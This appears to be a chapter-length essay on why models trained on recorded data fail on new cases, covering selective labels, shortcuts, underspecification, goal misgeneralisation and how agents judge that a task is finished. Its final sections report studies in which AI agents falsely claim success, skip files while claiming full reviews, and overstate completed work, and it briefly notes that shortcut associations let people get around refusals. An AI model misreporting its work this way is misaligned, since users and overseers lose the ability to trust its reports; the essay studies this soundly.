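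Suppose an experienced employee on a refund line can hear in a caller's voice when they are about to give up on the company, and offers those callers their money back. The company keeps only transcripts. These contain pairs of nearly identical requests, one with a refund and one without, so a model trained on them learns only how often such requests end in a refund. More transcripts would not help it predict which callers get one, but audio recordings might, even if the employee could never explain what they listen for.

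Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle to learning from recorded data when the work is done in text, as much programming is. It matters more in work that depends on how a patient looks or how a material feels, and in offices where people settle things in conversation and file only the result.

### Events after the cut-off date

A language model learns from text that stops at some date, its training cut-off. It can't learn what happened afterwards from more text written before that date. The training text also includes less about events just before the cut-off, because people keep writing about an event for years.

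In November 2025, shortly before Google released its model Gemini 3 to the public, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described trying to convince it that the year was 2025. The model insisted that it was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it recent news articles, it accused him of trying to trick it with fakes. He then noticed that he had left its search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model accepted the date.

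The missing fact was trivial and the mistake did no damage, but the model made it even though Karpathy had stated the fact in the conversation. The training text, almost all from before 2025, included many invented stories set in later years and hardly any real news from them, so a fake was a reasonable guess. A correct statement in the input may therefore not be enough to correct a model if the training data make that statement look improbable.

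In other cases the rules themselves change, as when a statute is repealed, which is an example of concept shift. Fagan (2022), in *The Un-Modeled World*, applies the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's two conditions for learning, which are that the machine can detect a pattern and that the pattern recurs in a sufficiently similar context. Fagan imagines that Ke Jie, a leading Go player, changes the rules so that players can capture pieces only at the edges of the board. Ke Jie would then easily beat the program AlphaGo until it had retrained. Fagan expects the same in law. A system can do well in areas that are nearly static, but it will need continual updating where people keep inventing new arrangements.

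Fagan concludes that nobody will achieve perfect prediction in law. That seems right, but lawyers can't foresee every new statute either. They can read a statute on the day it passes. AlphaGo's input was a board position, with no place for a new rule, whereas a language model can at least receive the text of the statute in its prompt. Karpathy's experience suggests that having the text doesn't guarantee the model will apply it well.

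### Outcomes of actions nobody took

A bank finds out whether people repay a loan only if it lends to them, and a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that in each case earlier decisions determine which outcomes the data contain, and uses the established name for this, selective labels. The asthmatic patients whom no doctor sent home are a medical example.

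Suppose a bank approved 60 percent of its loan applicants, and 10 percent of those defaulted. What share of all applicants would have defaulted if the bank had approved everyone? Let r be the unknown default rate among the people it refused. Then

default rate of all applicants = 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × r

If every refused applicant would have repaid, the default rate among all applicants would be 6 percent, and if none would have, it would be 46 percent. The bank's records are consistent with any rate in that range. Dominitz and Manski (2025) give the general rule in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*: without assumptions, the width of the range equals the share of cases whose outcomes are missing, which here is 40 percentage points.

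With 1,000 applications, the default rate among approved applicants has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. With a million, the margin falls below 0.1 points. More applications make the two ends of the range more precise, but the ends stay 40 points apart.

Election polls are an extreme case. In one poll from May 2024 that Dominitz and Manski discuss, 54.4 percent of the people who answered supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted answered. If we assume nothing about those who didn't answer, Trump's support could have been anywhere between 0.7 and 99.4 percent.

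A model's measured accuracy has the same weakness. If 60 percent of applicants are approved and the model predicts correctly for 90 percent of those, its accuracy across all applicants could be anything from 54 to 94 percent. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, point out that this could undermine regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but a company that measures accuracy only on the outcomes it observed may misjudge it for the people it turned away.

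### Assumptions that narrow the range

Any narrower answer needs an assumption about the refused applicants. The table shows what several assumptions would do to the bank's range.

| Assumption | Default rate of refused applicants | Default rate of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 6 to 46% |
| Refused applicants would default exactly as often as approved ones | 10% | 10% |
| They would default at least as often, and at most three times as often | 10 to 30% | 10 to 18% |
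| Their credit card defaults are as good a guide to loan defaults as those of approved applicants | 20 to 40% | 14 to 22% |
| Applications go at random to a lenient or a strict loan officer | 9 to 59% | 9.6 to 29.6% |

The credit card row is based on the assumptions that 30 percent of refused applicants have defaulted on a card and that the card record matches the loan outcome for 90 percent of approved applicants. If the match is equally good for refused applicants, their loan default rate must be between 20 and 40 percent.

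For the last row, suppose the lenient officer approves 80 percent of applications and 12 percent of those borrowers default. The default rate among all applicants would then be between 9.6 and 29.6 percent. If the strict officer approves 40 percent and 6 percent of those borrowers default, the range is 2.4 to 62.4 percent. Random assignment makes the two groups of applicants alike, so the true rate must lie in both ranges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers in this way to train classifiers.

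The records can't show which of these assumptions is true. Suppose two towns' banks have identical files of applications, approvals and repayments, but in one town every refused applicant would have repaid, and in the other none would. No test of the files alone can distinguish the towns. Files can occasionally refute an assumption. If the two officers' ranges did not overlap, the bank would know that something was wrong with the claim of random assignment. But overlapping ranges don't prove the claim. The bank has better evidence if it ran the lottery itself.

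The most common assumption is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that refused applicants would default as often as approved applicants with the same recorded features. Dominitz and Manski accept this assumption where a known random process decides whose outcomes are missing, as in an ideal randomised trial. In other cases they find it hard to believe, because people usually make choices for reasons connected with the outcome. For example, a loan officer may refuse someone because of a detail that was never recorded. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) note in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* that applicants also turn down loan offers, and may have private information when they do.

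The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that the assumption that data are missing at random becomes more plausible as researchers record more background variables, because those variables are then more likely to include the reasons an answer is missing. Manski replied that this claim has no general foundation, and that an extra variable can make a true assumption false. Suppose a bank approves only friends of its owner, and friends are no more or less likely to default than anyone else. The outcomes are then missing at random. Suppose also that a broker accepts only clients who are friends of the owner or have steady jobs, and the bank starts to record who used the broker. Among the broker's clients, the approved applicants are friends, some without steady jobs, while the refused applicants are strangers who all have steady jobs. The refused applicants are therefore less likely to default,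 and the outcomes are no longer missing at random once the bank takes the broker into account.

Rambachan and colleagues recommend varying the assumption and reporting how the conclusions change. They tried this on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. Changing the assumption substantially changed which applicants counted as high risk. An analysis that ignored unrecorded differences between borrowers and other applicants suggested that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. Rambachan and colleagues calculated how large those unrecorded differences would have to be for the gap in accuracy to disappear, so that people who know the bank can judge whether differences of that size are plausible.

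Many statisticians find ranges like these too wide to use. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that William Cochran considered worst-case ranges for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them as too conservative. The textbook adds that such ranges for a treatment's effect often include zero, in which case they can't establish whether the treatment helps or harms.

But a wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose the bank approved 90 percent of applicants in some group and 5 percent of those defaulted. The default rate for the whole group is then between 4.5 and 14.5 percent, so a model that predicts default for everyone in it is wrong at least 85.5 percent of the time, whatever the refused applicants would have done. Liu and colleagues prove a more general result. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they can sometimes construct a replacement for an existing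 algorithm that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI systems built on current machine learning will do better than people at finding credible assumptions. They report that machine learning researchers mostly fill in missing values as if they were missing at random, and say they found no work in the field that uses weaker assumptions and accepts a range. They overlook the work on loan officers and on the Australian bank, which does both. Their main point still holds, because a more capable system analysing the same bank's files would face the same 40-point range, as would a more capable economist. Either could narrow the range by finding different data, and a bank can also deliberately collect some of the missing outcomes.

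### Indirect traces in large records

Large records often contain facts that nobody set out to record. In the pneumonia data, the model predicted a lower risk for patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who appear healthy. The file has no column for how healthy a patient looked, but the missing result reflects part of the doctor's judgement, including anything the doctor could not have put into words.

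Meehl's cinema-goer would leave traces too. He might buy painkillers, cancel a football match and keep his phone at home for three days. If w stands for these traces, a system can use P(u | x, w) instead of P(u | x). When the traces indicate a broken leg clearly enough, averaging over the unknown possibilities gives nearly the right answer. This is the strongest reason to expect larger and more varied records to compensate for some unrecorded facts, but the extra data must add new columns or richer material such as free text.

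Some unrecorded facts leave much better traces in the data than others. A refused loan leaves no repayment history, but the applicant's credit card record may hint at whether they would have repaid. Text written before a cut-off date contains no reports of later events, but it does contain forecasts of them. Traces also depend on habits that can change. A missing blood test result can indicate that a doctor thought the patient looked well, but it no longer does if the hospital starts ordering the test for everyone.

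In the pneumonia data, asthma indicated which patients had probably received intensive care. An insurer would have been right to use it to forecast deaths under existing hospital practice, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have taken intensive care away from the patients that care was protecting.

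## Why models that fit the data equally well disagree on new cases

Even a record with no missing facts and no wrong labels can leave the answers to new cases open. Suppose a botanist describes mushrooms by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the cap is red, and these features fully determine whether a mushroom is poisonous. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions, and the botanist has tested mushrooms matching 1,000 of them. Each of the other 24 could be poisonous or safe, so 2²⁴ rules, about 16.8 million, fit the record. For any one of the 24, half of those rules classify it as poisonous and half as safe.

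Setting aside some of the tested mushrooms to check the rules doesn't narrow the choice. All 16.8 million rules are right about all 1,000 recorded descriptions, so each gets a perfect score on any test drawn from the record.

### No free lunch

The same count shows that no learning program is best in general. Suppose programs A and B both fit the record but disagree about ten of the 24 unseen descriptions. If A is right about seven of the ten, B is right about the other three. Reversing the true answers for those ten gives another possible truth, in which B is right about seven. Every possible truth has a partner of this kind, so A beats B in as many of them as B beats A. This is the no-free-lunch theorem. *Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, points out that it holds even if B guesses at random or is the worst predictor there is. Averaged over all 16.8 million possible truths,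 every program gets 12 of the 24 right.

The theorem weights every possible truth equally, though, and in most of them the 24 answers look random. Real mushrooms with similar features are often related and contain similar poisons. A program that favors regular rules can therefore do much better than chance, provided the world has the kind of regularity it favors. Researchers call this tendency a bias, a term that doesn't imply unfairness here.

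A strong bias can let a program learn from very few examples. Suppose a program is limited to rules that depend on at most one feature. There are 22 of these: "always poisonous", "never poisonous" and two for each feature. If one of them is true, ten descriptions drawn at random are enough to eliminate the other 21 at least 98 percent of the time. The program can then classify all 1,024 descriptions correctly, whereas a program with no preference among rules has no basis for classifying the last 24 even after seeing 1,000. But if the poison depends on a combination of features, the first program can never learn the right rule.

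The most common bias is towards simple rules, but which rules are simple depends on how people record the data. *Limitations* gives the example of a rule that is true when an odd number of three features are present. This rule is complicated to state in terms of the three features, but simple if the record has a column for "odd number present".

Nickel (2024), in *Epistemic limits of passive data collection in complex social systems*, notes the common criticism that the theorem assumes a universe hostile to learning, and proves a result that allows for some regularity. The result concerns data collected without control over the sampling, such as ratings from a film service, where users choose what to watch and a few popular films get most of the ratings. Under modest assumptions, no test on such ratings can reliably establish how well a model predicts most users' opinions of most films. Nickel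 gives every pair of user and film equal weight, so the problem is milder for a service that mainly needs to predict opinions of films people are likely to watch.

### Cows on grass

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of its training pictures show cows on green pastures and camels in deserts, so it learns to label green landscapes as cows and later fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach.

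In the extreme case, every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. No picture shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, and a rule could label each of these "cow" or "camel", so four rules fit the data. A program could go by shape or by background. It could also answer "cow" if either one suggests a cow, or only if both do. All four rules score 100 percent on the training pictures and on held-out pictures from the same collection. For a cow on a beach, two of them give "cow" and two give "camel". Background is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the training data but doesn't determine the right answer.

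If 5 percent of the pictures show the animals on the other background, a model that uses shape can score 100 percent in training, while one that uses only the background scores 95. Models often rely on the background anyway. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains why this happens in simple classifiers trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to reduce its errors. Early in training, the background helps with most pictures, so it gains influence. Once the model gets nearly everything right, too little error remains to drive the adjustments that would remove that influence. The model can also fit the few exceptions separately, which takes smaller adjustments than learning to do without the background.

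Sometimes the best possible score is higher with a shortcut than without it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. Like a missing blood test in the pneumonia records, the ink reflects a doctor's judgement, so it can't help a model that has to make the diagnosis before any doctor has looked.

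*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models also take shortcuts by relying on associations between sentence patterns and subject areas, and that people can exploit this to get around a model's refusals. The researchers did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that those models' training data contained the associations.

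### Identical training, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person at first infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days, so early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. But at the peak, 30 percent of the population is infected in the first case and less than 5 percent in the second.

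The team then looked for the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the same ImageNet pictures with the same procedure. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting values. The team also took BiT, a larger classifier trained on a much bigger collection, and ran its final training on ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting values. They gave all the models stress tests, which check behaviour that ordinary tests don't cover. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

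| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but on pixelated ones the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on the altered ones. Two ResNet-50 copies also typically gave different answers for 51 percent of the objects in unusual settings, compared with 25 percent of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

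Underspecification explains why the copies differ, but not why they all do badly. The spread among them is much smaller than the overall drop in accuracy. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 percentage points, and choosing the best of the 50 copies would not have recovered most of that.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in medicine and language. The performance of ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The team also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test, but some relied heavily on gender stereotypes about occupations and others much less. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women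 in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

### Training across varied environments

One remedy is to collect data from several environments, such as different countries or hospitals, and record which environment each example came from. Suppose that 80 percent of the animals on grass are cows in one country and 90 percent in another. A green background is then a more reliable sign of a cow in the second country, while the shape of a cow is the same in both. Pooling the pictures without recording their country hides this difference.

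An ice cream stand can illustrate a numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues. Warm weather raises sales, and customers throw the wrappers in nearby bins. In suitable units, the temperature has variance σ², sales equal the temperature plus random variation with variance σ², and the wrapper count equals sales plus random variation with variance 1. The table shows the weights in the best linear forecast of sales for two towns.

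| Forecast uses | Town with σ² = 10 | Town with σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 1 |
| Wrappers | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 temperature, 0.91 wrappers | 0.05 temperature, 0.95 wrappers |

The forecast that uses both temperature and wrappers is the most accurate in each town, because the number of wrappers in the bins nearly equals the number of sales. It fails in a town where the council empties the bins more often. Only the forecast from temperature alone has the same weight in both towns, and it still works when the bins are empty. Invariant risk minimization, a method from Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features of this kind by searching for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is the best one in every environment.

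Invariant risk minimization provably works under some conditions. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a setting where some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere and others vary by environment. If the features combine linearly to form the input, the method finds the best classifier that uses only the stable features, provided there are more training environments than varying features. With fewer environments, it also relies on varying features. This result assumes unlimited data from each environment, so if there are 100 varying features and the training pictures come from three countries, more pictures from those countries would not help. If the features combine non-linearly, a classifier can look almost ideal in training and still be wrong nearly every time in a new environment where the varying features' relationship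 to the label is reversed.

A model can be right in infinitely many training environments and still fail on a new case. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example with two features, which could be shape (1 for a cow, 0 for a camel) and greenness (1 for grass, 0 for sand). A rule that answers "cow" if shape plus half the greenness is above 0.75 is right about all four combinations, so it makes no errors in any environment made up of them. But it labels a camel as a cow if the greenness is 2, a value absent from training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that in linear classification no algorithm can guarantee success if the stable features can take values outside the range covered in training. If both kinds of features stay within that range, they obtain a guarantee by also limiting how much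 information the representation keeps about the input.

Results in practice have been modest. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss simple stable patterns and perform worse than ordinary training. PACS is a standard test in which a model trains on pictures in three styles, such as photographs and cartoons, and then classifies pictures in a fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists average PACS accuracies of 83.8 percent for ordinary training, 81.1 percent for invariant risk minimization and 87.3 percent for the best method it compares. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed, a standardised comparison of 14 methods, showed that most previously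 reported gains came from inconsistent evaluation.

A newer approach tries to remove a shortcut after training, once someone has identified it. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each input so that the shortcut takes different values, then average the language model's predictions over the rewritten versions. They prove that the best predictor that ignores the shortcut is a weighted average of this kind, but the right weights depend on the training distribution and in general can't be worked out from the finished model and unlabelled new cases. Their practical method, which chooses between several ways of averaging, still performs nearly as well as models given extra training on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.

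### When accuracy carries over

Across many models, though, a test score is often a very good guide to accuracy in new settings. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data. They plotted the two against each other on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. Models that did better on familiar data generally did better on shifted data too. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected set of pictures, a straight line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in shifted accuracy. For 162 satellite-image classifiers, tested on later years and on whichever region they handled worst, it accounted for 98.4 percent.

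These results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues, because Miller and colleagues compared models of widely different quality, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies with almost identical test scores. The ordinary test is useful for choosing between a weak model and a strong one, but it is little help in choosing among 50 copies that score almost the same on it.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including a task in which models look for breast cancer in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with about 95 percent accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on images from the new hospital.

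Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined the same task more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of each network for different lengths of time and found that longer training often raised accuracy on familiar images while lowering it on images from the new hospital. Comparing only models trained for the same length of time hides this pattern. Four of five further datasets also showed such trade-offs to some extent. When there is such a trade-off, a developer who always keeps the version that scores best on familiar data will discard the versions that work best elsewhere.

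Wrong labels can produce the same reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments with handwritten digits whose colours partly predicted their labels. Models that did better on familiar digits also did better on shifted ones when few labels were wrong, but did worse on the shifted ones when many were.

An average over all the shifted cases can hide a reversal within a large group. Suppose a new model lowers accuracy from 70 to 68 percent for 77 percent of patients but raises it from 60 to 90 percent for the rest. Overall accuracy still rises from about 68 to 73 percent. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for groups like this. Across models that classify chest X-rays, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted images had a correlation of 0.86, but the correlation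 was −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 images that made up 77 percent of the shifted collection.

Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset to make the correlation as low as possible, so a negative correlation is less surprising than it would be in a random subset. But they measured it on models they had not used to choose the images, and the correlation stayed positive in random subsets. The pattern was also medically meaningful, since models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. Such subsets vary a lot in size, and in PACS a clearly negative correlation appeared only in subsets with less than a tenth of the images.

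### An agent that ran past the coin

An agent, meaning a system that takes actions, can learn a shortcut and competently pursue the wrong result. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

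Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it had been trained for a different reward. The reward was correct, but reaching the coin and going to the right earned the same reward in every training level, even though the levels varied in layout and difficulty.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed more variety, and kept heading for that corner until the cheese appeared across quite a large area during training.

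There may also be no obvious right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem. Neither the agent nor a person could have told from the training examples alone whether colour or shape mattered. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a more general version. If two goals call for the same best actions throughout training but very different ones elsewhere, a procedure that guarantees only good performance in training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal. The proof shows that such an agent exists but does not establish how likely training is to produce it.

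Agents built on language models learn from much more varied material, and they receive their goals in words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one in simple grid worlds. When the agent needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded every time. However, objects that resembled goals but served no purpose still influenced its route. The researchers suspect that associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, compete with the instructions in the prompt.

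Training a model in one setting can also improve its performance in another. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that extra training on office tasks made a model better at programming. The researchers attribute such transfer to abilities that both kinds of work require, such as returning to the main goal after dealing with an obstacle.

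## How a system decides that it has finished

A level of CoinRun ends when the character touches the coin, so the agent never has to decide that it has finished. An agent that repairs a program or tidies a kitchen usually has to make that decision itself. It can fail to detect that it has completed the task, or report success without having done anything.

Language models learn to stop writing before anyone trains them to carry out tasks. Developers put a special marker at the end of each training document. A base model learns to predict this marker like any other token, so it learns where authors tend to stop. A guide to repairing a tap, for example, ends after the last instruction, even if the reader has not fixed the tap.

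An agent works in a loop in which a program around the model, known as a harness, passes the model's commands to tools and returns the results. A programmer can write a rule for ending the loop, such as "stop when the speed test reaches the target", but each kind of task needs its own rule. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) lists many agent frameworks that use the model's own signals to help decide when to stop. In one of the paper's simulated telecom tasks, the customer needed a connection of at least 200 megabits per second. The model signalled that the task was complete and the harness stopped, although the measured speed was 27.5 megabits per second.

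Whether a task is complete depends on the state of the world, but an agent sees only part of it. If a robot's camera points away from a lamp, the picture is the same whether the lamp is on or off. The state of the lamp is missing from the input, as the broken leg was missing from Meehl's formula. Unlike the formula, the robot can turn and look, so it also has to choose what to check before it stops.

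### Two scores for one task

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a test named VIGIL to measure carrying out a task separately from deciding when to stop. The test ran 20 models that can interpret images through 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. The episodes covered eight kinds of task, from pointing at a visible object to opening a container and moving what was inside, with limits of 5 to 40 steps. At each step the model received one picture from the robot's viewpoint and a text history of up to 20 turns, but no indication of whether its actions had worked.

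To end an episode itself, the model had to submit a report. For most tasks this was "success" or "fail", but if the task was to inspect an object, the report had to give its state, such as "open" or "closed". A program compared the report with the hidden state of the simulator and produced two scores:

W = share of episodes in which the goal condition holds at the end

B = share of episodes in which the goal condition holds and the model has submitted a correct report

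The difference W − B is the share of episodes in which the model reached the goal but did not correctly report it. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | W | B | Goal reached, no report (episodes) | False claims of success (episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 4 | 225 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 201 | 49 |
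| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4 | 302 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 15 | 650 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often. Doubao correctly reported 371 of its 404 successes, but InternVL did so for only 174 of its 399. In 201 others, InternVL ran out of steps without submitting a report, and it mostly kept moving around the house after reaching the goal. In the remaining 24, it submitted a wrong report.

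Claude Sonnet 4 falsely claimed success in 650 episodes, but its W and B scores differ by only 4.1 points because it reached few goals and almost always submitted a report. A small gap between the two scores therefore doesn't mean that a model's reports are reliable.

Chen and colleagues examined ten models in more detail. For each model, 65 to 88 percent of false claims of success came when it had made no measurable progress, not even by moving closer to the target. The model may have misjudged the scene, or it may have used "success" as a default way to end the episode, but VIGIL can't distinguish between these explanations.

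Correct reports came on average only 0.9 to 1.9 steps after the model reached the goal, so InternVL mostly failed by never reporting, not by reporting late. The researchers calculated that if every episode had ended with a report of "success", InternVL's B would have risen from 17.4 to 29.1 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's would have fallen from 21.1 to 16.0 percent.

The ability to stop can improve while the ability to act gets worse. The version of Qwen3-VL-32B that reasons before acting had a lower W than the standard version (30.7 percent versus 39.2) but a higher B (26.4 versus 18.9).

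Some of the gap comes from trouble with the report format rather than poor judgement. A small model, RoboBrain2.5-4B, scored zero on B in the inspection tasks because it answered "success" or "fail" when the test required the object's state. The wording of the instructions mattered less, since removing two warnings against claiming success too readily changed B by at most 4.8 points in any of the 20 model versions the researchers retested.

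### What feedback on actions repaired

A robot that keeps walking into a table may run out of steps before it has anything to report. To see how much of the reporting problem came from such obstacles, Chen and colleagues told ten models after each action whether an object was out of reach and whether something had blocked the robot's path. They did not tell the models whether they had completed the task.

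Models that already reported reasonably well improved a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's W rose by 13.9 points and its B by 13.0, so it correctly reported most of the additional successes. Both of Doubao's scores rose by about 12 points.

InternVL's robot had 7.4 blocked movements per episode instead of 11.9, but its B rose by only 1.5 points and it failed to report just as often as before. Claude Sonnet 4's share of episodes with false reports fell by 23 points, but the share in which it ran out of steps without reporting rose by 8.5 points, and its B rose by only 0.9 points. Removing obstacles did little to improve either model's judgement of when the work was complete.

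### Admitting failure

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on 25 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, such as stacking bowls or opening a microwave. The models controlled the robot by issuing commands and writing short programs. Each of the nine configurations paired a model with a particular harness and had three attempts per task. The agent ended an attempt by calling a command that reported whether it had succeeded. A hidden checker then scored the attempt.

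Success rates ranged from 2.7 to 73.3 percent. The table shows what the three most successful configurations did when they failed.

| Configuration | Failed attempts (of 75) | Admitted failure | Claimed success | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 20 | 70.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' harness | 38 | 36.8% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 29.3% | 26.8% | 43.9% |

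All the attempts without a claim had reached a limit on time or commands, so they aren't evidence about the agent's judgement. If we leave them out, GPT-6 Astra admitted failure in 14 of 17 cases, or 82 percent, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 52 percent with either harness. Claude Code's figure in the table is lower because it ran out of budget more often, not because it made more false claims. These samples are small, and Lyu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra only in Codex CLI, so the harness may explain part of the model's advantage.

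The other six configurations ended most attempts without a claim. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts. Gemini 3.6 Flash made 37 claims, 19 of which were false claims of success.

### Stopping too early

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines premature termination as stopping before a task is fully complete, and termination miss as continuing after it is complete, as InternVL did. It classifies both as failures of control flow, separate from failures of reasoning and tool use. An agent can fail by stopping too early even if every step it took was sound.

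An agent that doesn't check its work has little basis for deciding that the work is complete. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 research tasks based on published science. Each agent was supposed to work through six stages, from forming an idea to reviewing its own paper, and a run ended when the agent committed a final report or used up its budget. The researchers found 45 patterns of failure in 800 runs and attributed them to agents not habitually checking their results and revising their work. They attributed this weakness to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. But six of the eight used the same harness and no model ran in more than one, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the model and the harness well.

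Agents stop early even on tasks well within their abilities. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review file collections that were each small enough for the model to take in at once. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. This count was lenient, since one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read.

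In 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs, the agent misled the user about how much it had read. It claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of these runs and did not mention the gap in 27.5 percent. The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of these defects, while agents that had looked at every file missed 32.4 percent. The researchers made the collections demanding to review thoroughly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general.

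In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for software developers in ordinary use and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. Some of the mistakes were minor, such as a miscounted to-do list. But of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported "Done" after merging some changes and passing 225 tests, but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository.

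### What a claim of success is worth

A completion claim is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Suppose an agent finishes 70 percent of its tasks. It claims success on 95 percent of the finished tasks and on 60 percent of the unfinished ones. Then

P(finished | claim) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.665 / 0.845 ≈ 79%

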